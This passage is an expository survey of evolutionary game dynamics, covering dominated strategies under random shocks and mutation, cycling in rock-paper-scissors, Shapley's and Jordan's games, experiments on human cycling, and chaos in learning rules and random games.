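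One might expect even better results if agents could inherit the ability to optimise. Dekel and Scotchmer's second example shows otherwise. Some agents always play D, and the rest play a best reply to the previous period's population. In a population made up entirely of these optimisers, nobody would ever choose D. But suppose that half the population consists of D players and all the optimisers have just played Rock. Paper would have earned 0.5 × 2.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.225, so every optimiser switches to Paper. They then tie when they meet one another, and earn

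0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

The D players also earn 0.55 (0.5 × 1.1). In the next period the optimisers all move to Scissors, with the same result, and the two groups coexist indefinitely. If 60% of the population were optimisers, D players would earn 0.66 and optimisers 0.64, so the share of D players would grow. If D players were in the majority, their share would shrink, so the population returns to an even split.

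Dekel and Scotchmer report that D players survive in this example however short the period is. D is a dominated strategy, but the optimisers' rule does not dominate the rule "always play D", because the optimisers keep responding to a population that has already changed. However, the example depends on there being only two rules. An agent who played each gesture a third of the time would earn about 0.61 at the even split and could invade. The result is therefore evidence against this form of optimising, rather than against selection among a rich set of rules.

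### Random shocks to payoffs

Payoffs may also vary for reasons outside the game. *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) adds shocks that hit all users of a strategy at once, such as a change in demand or in the price of an input, so the shocks do not average out even in a large population. In this setting, one strategy dominates another if it earns more on average over the shocks.

Random shocks to growth make arithmetic and geometric means differ even in continuous time. In the biological version of the model, a strategy with average payoff u and shocks of size σ has a long-run growth rate of u − σ²/2, apart from a term common to all strategies. Suppose j earns 1.1 on average with σ = 0.5, while i always earns 1. The long-run rate for j is 1.1 − 0.125 = 0.975, so i eventually takes over although it earns less on average. Here j is a pure strategy that dominates i in average payoff,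 so large enough shocks can preserve a strategy that both the ordinary replicator dynamic and its discrete version would eliminate.

Cabrales proved that if the shocks are small enough, dominated strategies still die out with probability one, including those that become dominated only after several rounds of deletion. For a strategy dominated from the start, the proof works if 4kσ² is less than the domination margin d, where k is the number of independent sources of shocks and σ is the largest effect any source has on any strategy. With one source and a margin of 0.1, σ must be below 0.16. This condition is stricter than necessary in the example with i and j, where j wins as long as σ is below about 0.45. But some limit on σ is unavoidable, and it gets tighter as the margin shrinks.

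Cabrales also let newcomers arrive continually and choose strategies at random. If these mutations are rare and the shocks are again small, a dominated strategy is rare most of the time, but a run of favorable shocks can occasionally make it common. Without mutations, its share keeps falling, so it would need ever longer runs of favorable shocks to recover. Mutations stop the fall at a low level, so the run it needs does not keep growing.

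Whether dominated strategies survive also depends on how agents respond to payoff shocks. In *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2016), Mertikopoulos and Viossat found that when populations copy successful strategies, dominated strategies die out if the noise is low but can survive forever if it is high. If agents respond to accumulated payoffs instead of current ones, dominated strategies die out at any noise level. Viossat reports a similar result by Mertikopoulos and Moustakas for another stochastic version of the replicator dynamic. Good and bad shocks cancel as payoffs accumulate, so strategies with steadier payoffs gain no advantage from that steadiness.

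### Strategies that vanish but still matter

Even without shocks, rare mutations can give a dominated strategy lasting influence. The replicator-mutator dynamic is the replicator dynamic with a small fraction μ of offspring adopting a strategy at random. *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2011) examines where its rest points go as μ tends to zero. The rest points always approach Nash equilibria, so dominated strategies have no share in the limit. However, deleting those strategies before finding the limit can change the result.

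Consider a case that fits their model:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Strategies 1 and 2 both strictly dominate strategy 3. If we delete strategy 3, the other two always earn the same payoff, and mutations that choose each with equal probability lead to a 50–50 split.

Now keep strategy 3 and let a third of mutants adopt each strategy. Selection removes strategy 3 but mutation replenishes it, so its share settles at about 2μ/3. That gives strategy 1 an advantage of about 4μ/3 over strategy 2. Mutation pushes the two towards equal shares with a force that is also proportional to μ. As μ shrinks, the two forces weaken together and their balance stays the same. If l is strategy 1's share in the limit, the balance requires

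2l − 1 = 4l(1 − l),

which gives l = 0.81. Strategy 1 ends up with 81% of the population and strategy 2 with 19%, because of a strategy whose own share has gone to zero. If strategy 2 were the one that earned 3 against strategy 3, the shares would be reversed.

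## Why does play cycle forever in some games?

Play can cycle when every strategy that becomes popular makes a different strategy the best response. Depending on the payoffs, the cycles may die down, repeat or grow. All three outcomes are possible in rock-paper-scissors if we vary the size of wins and losses.

Let a win pay a, a loss cost b and a tie pay nothing:

- Rock earns F_R = a x_S − b x_P
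- Paper earns F_P = a x_R − b x_S
- Scissors earns F_S = a x_P − b x_R

The three payoffs add up to a − b at every state. When two different gestures meet, the winner gets a and the loser pays b, so the average payoff in the population is

F̄ = (a − b)(x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R).

Under the replicator dynamic, the growth rate of the product of the three shares is the sum of their growth rates:

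d/dt ln(x_R x_P x_S) = F_R + F_P + F_S − 3F̄ = (a − b)(1 − 3(x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R)).

The last bracket is zero when the three shares are equal and positive at every other state. The product itself is largest at equal shares, where it is 1/27, and it is zero if any gesture is missing. It therefore works as a measure of how close the population is to equilibrium, and its direction depends only on the sign of a − b:

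- If a is greater than b ("good" rock-paper-scissors), the product rises to 1/27 and the population spirals in to the equilibrium.
- If a equals b (the standard game), the product never changes and the population repeats the same closed loop.
- If b is greater than a ("bad" rock-paper-scissors), the product falls to zero and the population spirals out towards states where a gesture is missing.

Equal shares are the only Nash equilibrium in all three versions, so knowing the equilibrium isn't enough to predict which path the population will take.

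In the bad game, the population comes close to an all-Rock state, then an all-Paper state, then an all-Scissors state, and stays longer each time. While the population stays near all-Rock for T units of time, Scissors shrinks at rate b, so its share falls to about e^(−bT). When Paper takes over, Scissors grows at rate a and needs about bT/a units of time to recover. Each stay is therefore b/a times as long as the one before. If losses are twice as large as wins, each stay is twice as long as the last, and each full circuit takes eight times as long as the last.

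### Loops that average out to equilibrium

The closed loops of the standard game have a useful property. Since the average payoff is zero there, each share grows at a rate equal to its own payoff, and

ln x_i(T) − ln x_i(0) = the total of F_i from time 0 to T.

On a closed loop, x_i never gets close to zero, so the left-hand side stays bounded. Dividing by T shows that each gesture's average payoff over time tends to zero. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, all gestures must earn zero at the population's average state, so that state is the equilibrium, where shares are equal. This is true even if the population is never near equal shares.

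The argument works for any symmetric zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium p. The quantity that stays constant is then the product of the shares x_i, each raised to the power p_i. Paths in these games are also recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point the population keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. The path need not be a closed loop, and in larger games it may be chaotic.

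Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026) settled the case of four strategies in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*. If no strategy's share approaches zero, every interior path that isn't at rest is a closed loop, and nearby paths stay near it. Such a game has a line of equilibria, and each equilibrium gives a weighted product of the strategies' shares that stays constant along each path. One constant product confines the path to a closed surface in the three-dimensional space of population states, and a second confines it to the loop where two such surfaces cross.

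### The Shapley triangle

In the bad game, the time average of the replicator dynamic doesn't settle. Suppose again that each stay is twice as long as the previous one. At the end of a stay near all-Paper, that stay has taken up half the time so far, the Rock stay before it a quarter, the Scissors stay before that an eighth, and so on. The average shares are therefore 2/7 Rock, 4/7 Paper and 1/7 Scissors. At the end of the next stay, they are 1/7 Rock, 2/7 Paper and 4/7 Scissors. The average also circles the equilibrium, but along a fixed triangle inside the set of population states.

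The best response dynamic leads to the same triangle. Agents switch to whichever gesture is currently best, so the population moves straight towards the state where everyone plays it. That gesture earns 0 there, so its payoff tends to 0 at an exponential rate. At equal shares, each gesture earns (a − b)/3. In the good game this is positive, and the best payoff cannot fall below it because the three payoffs always add up to a − b, so the population stops at the equilibrium. In the bad game the equilibrium payoff is negative, so the population moves away from the equilibrium as the best payoff rises towards zero. When b is twice a, the states where the best payoff is exactly zero form a triangle whose corners have shares of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

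In *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) proved that the two dynamics agree in this way for rock-paper-scissors and two other games. They called the limiting figure a Shapley polygon, after Lloyd Shapley. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007) explained more generally why time averages of the replicator dynamic behave like paths of the best response dynamic.

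### Shapley's and Jordan's games

Shapley found the first cycle of this kind in 1964, while studying fictitious play. Under this learning rule, each player assumes that the opponent's future play will match the average of their past play, and chooses a best response to it. Fictitious play finds the equilibrium in zero-sum games, but Shapley constructed a game with three strategies per player in which it doesn't. He defined the game by inequalities between payoffs. The following numbers fit the pattern, with the row player's payoff first:

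| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player does best by matching the column player's number, and the column player does best by being one ahead. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose each number a third of the time. Suppose they start at row 1 and column 1:

1. The column player earns 1 and could earn 2, so they switch to column 2.
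2. The row player's payoff has now dropped to 1, so they switch to row 2.
3. The column player moves on to column 3, the row player follows to row 3, the column player returns to column 1 and the row player returns to row 1.

The six outcomes then repeat in the same order, but more and more slowly. Each player responds to the opponent's whole history, so a new choice has to continue long enough to outweigh all earlier play. With these payoffs, each run of the same outcome eventually lasts about 2.5 times as long as the previous one. By its end, each run accounts for about 60% of all play so far, so the overall frequencies never settle at a third each.

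Jordan's game, published in 1993, is a version of matching pennies with three players who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player gets 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. If all three choose heads, only player 3 fails, so player 3 switches to tails. Player 2 then switches to tails to match player 3, and player 1 switches to match player 2. Now all three have chosen tails and player 3 is failing again, so the same sequence of switches brings everyone back to heads.

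Play here also cycles through six outcomes. When one player switches, the player who depends on them keeps the old choice until recent losses cancel the gains from the previous two runs. Each run is therefore as long as the previous two together, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and lasts about 1.62 times as long as the one before. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time, but play moves away from it.

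### Which cycles are stable?

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, worked out which cycles can attract play in games with any number of players. They represent a game by its preference graph. Each point on the graph is an outcome (one pure strategy for each player), and an arrow runs from one outcome to another if a single player can make that move without lowering their own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of outcomes that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. In Shapley's and Jordan's games, the only sink equilibrium is the six-outcome cycle, and arrows lead into it from the remaining outcomes.

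Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that every cycle that is a sink equilibrium attracts all nearby paths of the replicator dynamic, whatever the exact sizes of the payoffs. This had been hard to show even for Jordan's game, where earlier proofs relied on special payoffs or symmetry.

Other cycles need a test, because players sometimes have more than one improving move. The test keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned so far. Between two switches these totals grow at constant rates, so a matrix can convert the totals at one switch into the totals at the next. Multiplying the matrices for all the switches in a cycle gives a single matrix for a complete lap. Borderline cases aside, the cycle is stable under the best response dynamic if two conditions hold:

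- The matrix's largest eigenvalue is a real number greater than 1, and every other eigenvalue is smaller in size.
- The totals given by its eigenvector make the players switch in the assumed order.

The eigenvalue is the factor by which each lap is longer than the last, about 18 for Jordan's game with the payoffs above. The test's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the length of the cycle. However, the test only checks a proposed cycle, and nobody knows whether there is an equally fast way to find one.

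The same test works for the replicator dynamic, because it has the same stable cycles as the best response dynamic. As the running totals grow, so do the gaps between them, and the replicator dynamic puts nearly all of each population on the strategy with the highest total. It then follows almost the same path as the best response dynamic.

A cycle of four outcomes can involve only two players, each switching between two strategies, as in ordinary matching pennies. Its growth factor is exactly 1, so laps don't lengthen and the time average converges to a Nash equilibrium if no player has a better strategy outside the cycle. Krishna and Sjöström showed in 1998 that the time averages of longer cycles don't converge this way in two-player games with an interior equilibrium. This helps to explain why fictitious play converges when one player has only two strategies but can fail to converge when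 both have three.

### A game that defeats many dynamics at once

Hofbauer and Swinkels constructed a game in 1996 for which a single argument covers a broad class of dynamics, including all four introduced earlier. Agents meet at random and choose among four strategies, and e is a small positive number:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | e |
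| Strategy 2 | e | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | e | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 4 | 0 | −1 | e | 0 |

Strategies 1 and 3 lower each other's payoffs, and so do 2 and 4. Each strategy also earns a small bonus against the one before it, and strategy 1 earns it against strategy 4. In the only Nash equilibrium, a quarter of the population plays each strategy.

First set e to zero and consider the quantity

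P = −(x_1 x_3 + x_2 x_4).

Each strategy's payoff is then the rate at which P rises as that strategy's share rises. If agents on the whole move from strategies with lower payoffs to those with higher payoffs, P must increase. At equal shares P is −1/8, so a population that starts with a higher P, such as −0.08 at shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, can never reach equal shares. It ends up where P is zero and no two harmful opposites are both in use.

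When e is slightly positive, the population can no longer rest at those states, because agents do better by moving from strategy 1 to 2, then to 3, to 4 and back to 1. But the bonus is too small to reverse the increase in P on the boundary that separates this region from the equilibrium, so the population keeps cycling far from the only equilibrium. How small e must be depends on the dynamic and on how far P starts above −1/8.

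### Losing every strategy that an equilibrium uses

One candidate for describing cycling play is correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player which strategy to use. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but many games also have correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria. Under some simple learning rules, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria in every game.

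The replicator dynamic doesn't always do this, as Viossat (2009) showed in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*. His game adds a fourth strategy to bad rock-paper-scissors. With one choice of his parameters, the payoffs are:

| | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
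| Scissors | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Fourth | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

If everyone plays Fourth, anyone who switches to another strategy loses 0.05, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the game's only correlated equilibrium. A population split equally among the three gestures is no longer in equilibrium, because each gesture earns −0.3 and Fourth would earn −0.25.

But the population may never come near equal shares. If it starts with few Fourth players and one of the gestures nearly absent, it spirals outwards as in the bad game. Near all-Rock, the average payoff is about 0, and Fourth earns −0.25. When Rock and Paper each have half the population, the average payoff is −0.225, the lowest it gets while one gesture is missing. Fourth therefore earns less than the average throughout the cycle and dies out. The remaining strategies are ones that no correlated equilibrium uses, so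 the average of play over time cannot approach a correlated equilibrium.

Viossat proved that this also happens under the best response and BNN dynamics and under every monotone dynamic that varies smoothly with the state and payoffs, though the payoffs may have to be adjusted for the dynamic. The result still holds after small changes to the payoffs and, under the best response and replicator dynamics, when some agents play mixed strategies. A population that starts close enough to the equilibrium will still converge to it, but under the replicator, best response and BNN dynamics, Viossat could make the set of starting points that lead there as small as he liked.

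Viossat (2015), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, found that a game can have a single Nash equilibrium whose strategies all die out from almost every starting point under the replicator and best response dynamics.

### Cycling can pay more or less than equilibrium

Players can do better on a cycle than at equilibrium. In Jordan's game, two of the three players succeed at every outcome on the cycle, so the average payoff is 2/3. At equilibrium, each player succeeds only half the time. In Shapley's game with the payoffs above, the two players earn a total of 3 on the cycle and 2 at equilibrium. In 2011, Kleinberg, Ligett, Piliouras and Tardos studied a family of games with the same structure as Jordan's. Biggar and Papadimitriou report that payoffs on the cycle in these games could exceed equilibrium payoffs by an arbitrarily large amount.

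Cycling can also leave a population earning much less than it could. If Fourth earned 10 against itself instead of 0 in Viossat's game, everyone could earn 10 by playing Fourth. But this change would make almost no difference while Fourth is rare, so the population would still settle into the cycle and earn about 0.

### Do people cycle?

Standard rock-paper-scissors is a poor test of whether people cycle, because average play over a cycle equals the equilibrium. The same is true of the bad version, at least if players move around the triangle at a steady pace. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2008) shows that if players give more weight to recent experience, average play can settle at a point even while play keeps cycling. This point, called the TASP ("time average of the Shapley polygon"), can lie well away from the Nash equilibrium in games with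 less symmetric payoffs, so experimenters can tell the two apart.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, used two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option called Dumb, which earned 90 against rock, paper or scissors and 0 against itself. In the Nash equilibrium of both versions, people choose Dumb half the time. Learning should lead to this equilibrium in the stable version, and to a cycle on which nobody chooses Dumb in the unstable version. The 144 participants were split into groups of 12 and played in random pairs for up to 80 rounds. Half the groups earned 2.5 times as much money per point as the other half.

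In the unstable game with high stakes, people chose Dumb 26% of the time, compared with about 40% in the stable game. Learning theory predicts a difference in this direction, while Nash equilibrium predicts none. But 26% is still well above zero, and with low stakes people chose Dumb 37% of the time in the unstable game, only slightly less than in the stable one. People also tended to choose Dumb more often over time, even in the unstable game. Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that people responded only weakly to payoffs. The researchers couldn't rule out that 20 of the 144 participants were choosing at random.

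That study reported no cycles. Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy also reported none in a 2012 experiment with the bad, standard and good games. A loss was 1 in each game, and a win was 0.1, 1 and 3 respectively. Average play was close to equilibrium in all three games, although groups strayed further from it in the bad game.

Both experiments had people choose simultaneously in separate rounds. Evolutionary models assume gradual change, so *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) let people adjust their choices continuously. Groups of eight played for three minutes at a time, each person against the average choice of the others. A coloured map on the screen showed the current payoff of every possible mixture. In one continuous treatment, choices took effect at once. In the other, they moved gradually towards the point a person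 had clicked, taking ten seconds to go from one pure strategy to another. Two further treatments used separate rounds, one with mixed choices and one with pure choices.

The stable and unstable games had the same equilibrium, with 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors and an average payoff of 48. The equilibrium is unstable under the best response dynamic if the product of the three losses, measured relative to a tie, exceeds the product of the three wins. In the unstable game the losses were 60, 60 and 30 and the wins 12, 12 and 6, and in the stable game these numbers were swapped. The table compares average play in the unstable game with the two predictions:

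| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 48.0 |
| TASP | 0.242 | 0.310 | 0.449 | 51.1 |
| Continuous, instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.8 |
| Continuous, slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.1 |
| Rounds, mixed choices | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.7 |
| Rounds, pure choices | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.7 |

In all four treatments of the unstable game, the shares differed from the Nash prediction in the direction of the TASP, and people earned more than the equilibrium payoff. The TASP was therefore the better predictor, although Cason and colleagues could statistically reject it in two of the treatments. In the stable game, the Nash equilibrium was a fairly good approximation, and average payoffs were within half a point of 48.

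The continuous treatments also produced clear cycles. When choices moved gradually, groups in the unstable game typically circled the equilibrium about ten times in three minutes. They circled in the predicted direction, and they changed direction when the experimenters reversed the order in which the gestures beat one another.

The size of the cycles fitted the theory less well. In the stable game, where cycles should have died out, they shrank but never disappeared. In the unstable game they were larger, as predicted, but smaller than the Shapley triangle. The replicator dynamic predicts even larger cycles that reach the edge of the set of population states, so it predicted cycle size less accurately than the best response dynamic. Cason and colleagues think the best fit is a version of the best response dynamic in which people make frequent errors.

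*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* reports no clear cycles when people played the stable game in separate rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this. It corrects two mathematical errors in the method for counting cycles, applies the method across the whole range of possible states, and finds significant cycles in all the treatments with separate rounds. If that is right, people cycle even in the conditions in which earlier experimenters reported no cycles.

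## When does play become chaotic, and how common is that?

In a chaotic system, two populations that start in almost the same state follow similar paths for a while and then diverge completely, although nothing in the rules is random. The usual numerical test is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a tiny gap between two paths grows. If it is positive and the paths stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic. More accurate measurement extends forecasts only slightly. If the gap doubles at every step, for example, measuring the starting state ten times as accurately adds three or four steps.

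Mathematicians often prove that a system has a property called Li-Yorke chaos. This means there is an uncountable set of starting states such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and then move apart again, infinitely often. The set may be so small that a randomly chosen starting state almost never belongs to it. A system can therefore be chaotic in this sense even if practically every path ends in a regular cycle.

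### How many strategies does chaos need?

In continuous time, the current state determines where the population goes next, so a path can never cross itself. With two strategies, the state is a single number that can only rise or fall towards a rest point. With three, the possible states form a flat triangle, where a path that cannot cross itself can only approach a point, a loop or a circuit of rest points joined by paths (as in bad rock-paper-scissors). Four strategies add a third dimension, in which one part of a path can pass over another, so four is the minimum for chaos in a single population. In discrete time, the population jumps from state to state without passing through those in between, so chaos is possible with only two strategies.

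Skyrms (1992), in *Chaos and the explanatory significance of equilibrium*, presented numerical evidence of chaos in the replicator dynamic with four strategies. A single path traced a strange attractor, a set that attracts nearby paths and on which motion is chaotic. The example comes from the standard Lotka-Volterra equations in ecology. For three interacting species, these equations can be rewritten as a replicator dynamic with four strategies, and Arneodo, Coullet and Tresser had already found a strange attractor in them. With enough strategies, the replicator dynamic can approximate any dynamical system, including the Lorenz equations, the best-known example of chaos.

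In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in an even more familiar setting, where two players learn rock-paper-scissors from experience, each following the replicator dynamic. Each player's mix has two free dimensions, so the state has four. Because the game is zero-sum, one quantity stays constant along every path, which leaves three dimensions, the minimum needed for chaos. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) explains that the chaotic paths are finely interwoven with regular ones, so one cannot tell in advance which kind a given starting state will produce.

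The chaos in Sato, Akiyama and Farmer's game depends on ties benefiting one player at the other's expense. With ordinary payoffs, *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports no chaos between two players, but finds it numerically when three players each play both of the others.

### Three updates with the same limit

Discrete time makes chaos possible in much smaller games. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three models that all turn into the replicator dynamic as the time step δ shrinks to zero:

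- Species competition: x_i(next) = x_i · (1 + δF_i) / (1 + δF̄)
- Pairwise imitation: x_i(next) = x_i + δ x_i (F_i − F̄)
- Exponential weights: x_i(next) = x_i e^(δF_i) / Σ_j x_j e^(δF_j)

In the first rule, F_i is strategy i's number of offspring per unit of time. This is the same as the rule with background fitness C when δ = 1/C. The second rule applies the copying rule behind the replicator dynamic in separate rounds. The third is a standard learning algorithm that keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned and gives each strategy a share proportional to the exponential of δ times its total.

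Falniowski and Mertikopoulos apply all three to a congestion game with two strategies, A and B, where each strategy pays less as more agents choose it. Let x be the share playing A. With the payoff coefficients scaled to add up to 1, A earns p(1 − x) and B earns (1 − p)x, so A's advantage is p − x. Under the replicator dynamic, the population converges to the equilibrium x = p from every interior state.

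Suppose p = 0.45 and the population starts with 30% playing A. With a step of 1, the three rules behave much alike. After ten updates, A has 43.2% under species competition and 44.0% under each of the other two, and all three are still approaching 45%. With a step of 13, the percentages playing A are:

| Updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species competition | 41.0 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
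| Pairwise imitation | 71.0 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 48.6 | 36.9 | 61.4 |
| Exponential weights | 75.1 | 5.7 | 90.9 | 2.5 | 86.5 | 2.8 |

Species competition reaches the equilibrium faster than before. Exponential weights settles into a cycle in which A's share alternates between about 2.7% and 87.3%. Pairwise imitation is chaotic. If A starts at 30.1% instead of 30%, its share after ten updates is 26% instead of 74%. On average, the gap nearly doubles with each update until it is as large as the fluctuations in A's share.

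Imitation and exponential weights overshoot because agents respond to current payoffs, which change as the agents switch strategies. When 30% of the population plays A, A has an advantage of 0.15, and a large step carries the population far past the point where that advantage disappears. Species competition doesn't overshoot in the congestion game because each update divides the distance from the equilibrium p by 1 + δx(1 − x), so the population never passes p. But the same rule does not converge in every game. Dekel and Scotchmer's generations follow it with C = 0, which corresponds to an infinite step, and they spiral away from equal shares.

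Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove what happens at each step size:

- Under species competition, the population always converges to equilibrium.
- Under imitation and exponential weights, it converges if δ is at most 2/(p(1 − p)), or about 8.1 when p = 0.45.
- Beyond that threshold, imitation never becomes unstable if p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, because shares would leave the range from 0 to 1 first. For p between about 0.444 and 0.556, large enough steps produce Li-Yorke chaos.
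- Exponential weights becomes Li-Yorke chaotic at large enough steps for every p except exactly 1/2, where nearly every path approaches a two-state cycle.

The threshold for chaos can be much higher under exponential weights than under imitation. When p = 0.45, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos detect a cycle of period three, which implies Li-Yorke chaos, at a step of about 12.5 under imitation and 55.5 under exponential weights. *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolutionary Dynamics in Discrete Time* (2011) had already reported periodic and chaotic behaviour in a discrete replicator equation with two strategies.

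A step of 13 is so large that, when almost nobody plays A, a single exponential weights update multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 350. Even a small learning rate can produce a step this large, because delays grow with traffic. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) studies the same game with N users choosing between two routes. The effective step is N · ln(1/(1 − ε)), where ε is the learning rate. If ε is 1%, about 1,300 users bring the step to 13.

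### How often does learning fail to settle?

These examples show that chaos is possible, but not how common it is, because people had to look for them. To estimate its frequency, several researchers generated games at random and simulated learning in them.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 moves each. Their learning rule, experience-weighted attraction, gives each move a score Q_i that grows with the payoff the move would have earned and fades with time:

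Q_i(next) = (1 − α) Q_i + F_i

A player then chooses move i with probability proportional to e^(βQ_i). Here α is the rate of forgetting, and β measures how strongly choices respond to scores. If α is zero, this is exponential weights with step size β.

Galla and Farmer set β to 0.01 and varied α and the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. A correlation of −1 makes the game zero-sum, and 0 makes the players' payoffs unrelated. Learning tended to settle when games were close to zero-sum and players forgot quickly. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, it tended to cycle or become chaotic. Players went through long periods of almost never using some moves, with probabilities as low as 10^(−72), followed by bursts of heavy use.

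Parameters fitted to human experiments give a ratio α/β of about 0.03, which can fall in the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. But those experiments used games with only a few moves, so they are weak evidence about how people would play large ones. Play can also settle without reaching an equilibrium. As α/β increases, players come closer to choosing all moves equally often, whatever the payoffs, so some of the stability comes from players learning very little.

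Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to m players. When payoffs are unrelated and the number of moves is very large, learning settles to a unique point only if

α/β > √(e(m − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

This threshold is 1.6 for two players, 2.3 for three and 4.9 for ten, so larger groups have to forget faster to settle. In two-player zero-sum games, any forgetting is enough for play to settle, but with three or more players chaos persists over a range of forgetting rates. Simulations with two to five players broadly agreed with the theory. The fit was worse with five players because computing limits restricted each player to a choice of four moves. When payoffs were positively correlated, players with long memories usually settled at one of several points, depending on where they started.

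Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the payoffs that predicts whether learning will settle. They let two players take turns choosing the best response to the other's last move. This process must end either at a pure Nash equilibrium, where neither player wants to switch, or in a repeating cycle. For each game they calculated

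moves per player on cycles / (moves per player on cycles + number of pure equilibria).

A game with one equilibrium and one cycle on which each player uses two moves scores 2/3.

They then simulated six learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, from 100 starting points each. The rules were reinforcement learning, fictitious play, a discrete replicator dynamic with a step of 0.1, experience-weighted attraction with and without noise, and a version in which players anticipate each other's learning. For every rule, the score predicted how often learning failed to settle, with a weighted R² above 0.75. This held for groups of games with the same cycles and equilibria, not for individual games. Paths that failed to settle did not generally follow the best-response cycles, and under experience-weighted attraction they were typically chaotic.

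Cycles were common. With 30 moves and unrelated payoffs, 84% of games had at least one cycle, 36% had no pure equilibrium, and the average score was 0.70. With 10 moves and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games had no cycles. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even in games where each player has two moves.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, give exact results for several kinds of two-player game. The table shows the expected number of pure equilibria with n moves per player:

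| Type of game | Formula | With 10 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated payoffs | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric (swapping roles swaps payoffs) | 2 − 1/n | 1.9 |
| Zero-sum | (n!)² / (2n − 1)! | 0.0001 |
| Identical payoffs for both players | n² / (2n − 1) | 5.3 |

When both players receive the same payoff, every path of alternating best responses ends at an equilibrium. In the other three types, the length of the longest cycle typically grows in proportion to the square root of n.

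Karelas and colleagues also survey results that make non-convergence look less inevitable. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini gave the two players equal payoffs at each outcome with some fixed probability, and independent payoffs otherwise. Alternating best responses reach a pure equilibrium with high probability once the game is large enough, however small the chance of equal payoffs. Heinrich and colleagues found that players who take turns in a fixed rotation rarely reach a pure equilibrium in large games, even if one exists. They usually reach one if the order is random and there are many players.

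### What the random games leave out

The percentages above describe random games, and nobody knows how closely real games resemble them. Galla and Farmer, Sanders and colleagues, and Pangallo and colleagues all drew payoffs from a normal distribution and kept them fixed while players learned. The players' payoffs at the same outcome could be correlated, but payoffs at different outcomes were independent. Real payoffs usually have more structure. A firm that charges £10.00 earns about as much as it would at £10.01, whereas in a random game the two payoffs would be unrelated.

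Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach with Robert May's work on ecosystems. May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, which led ecologists to ask what makes many real ones stable. Random games can likewise serve as a baseline for studying real ones. Best-response cycles do not occur in games where players' incentives align, or where repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves one outcome. Such games are rare among large random games but may be common among the games people actually play.

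The many-player results also don't carry over directly to population games. In Sanders and colleagues' games, each player's payoff depends on which player takes which action, so every extra player adds dimensions. In a population game, payoffs depend only on the share of players using each strategy, so the state is still one-dimensional when a million commuters choose between two routes.

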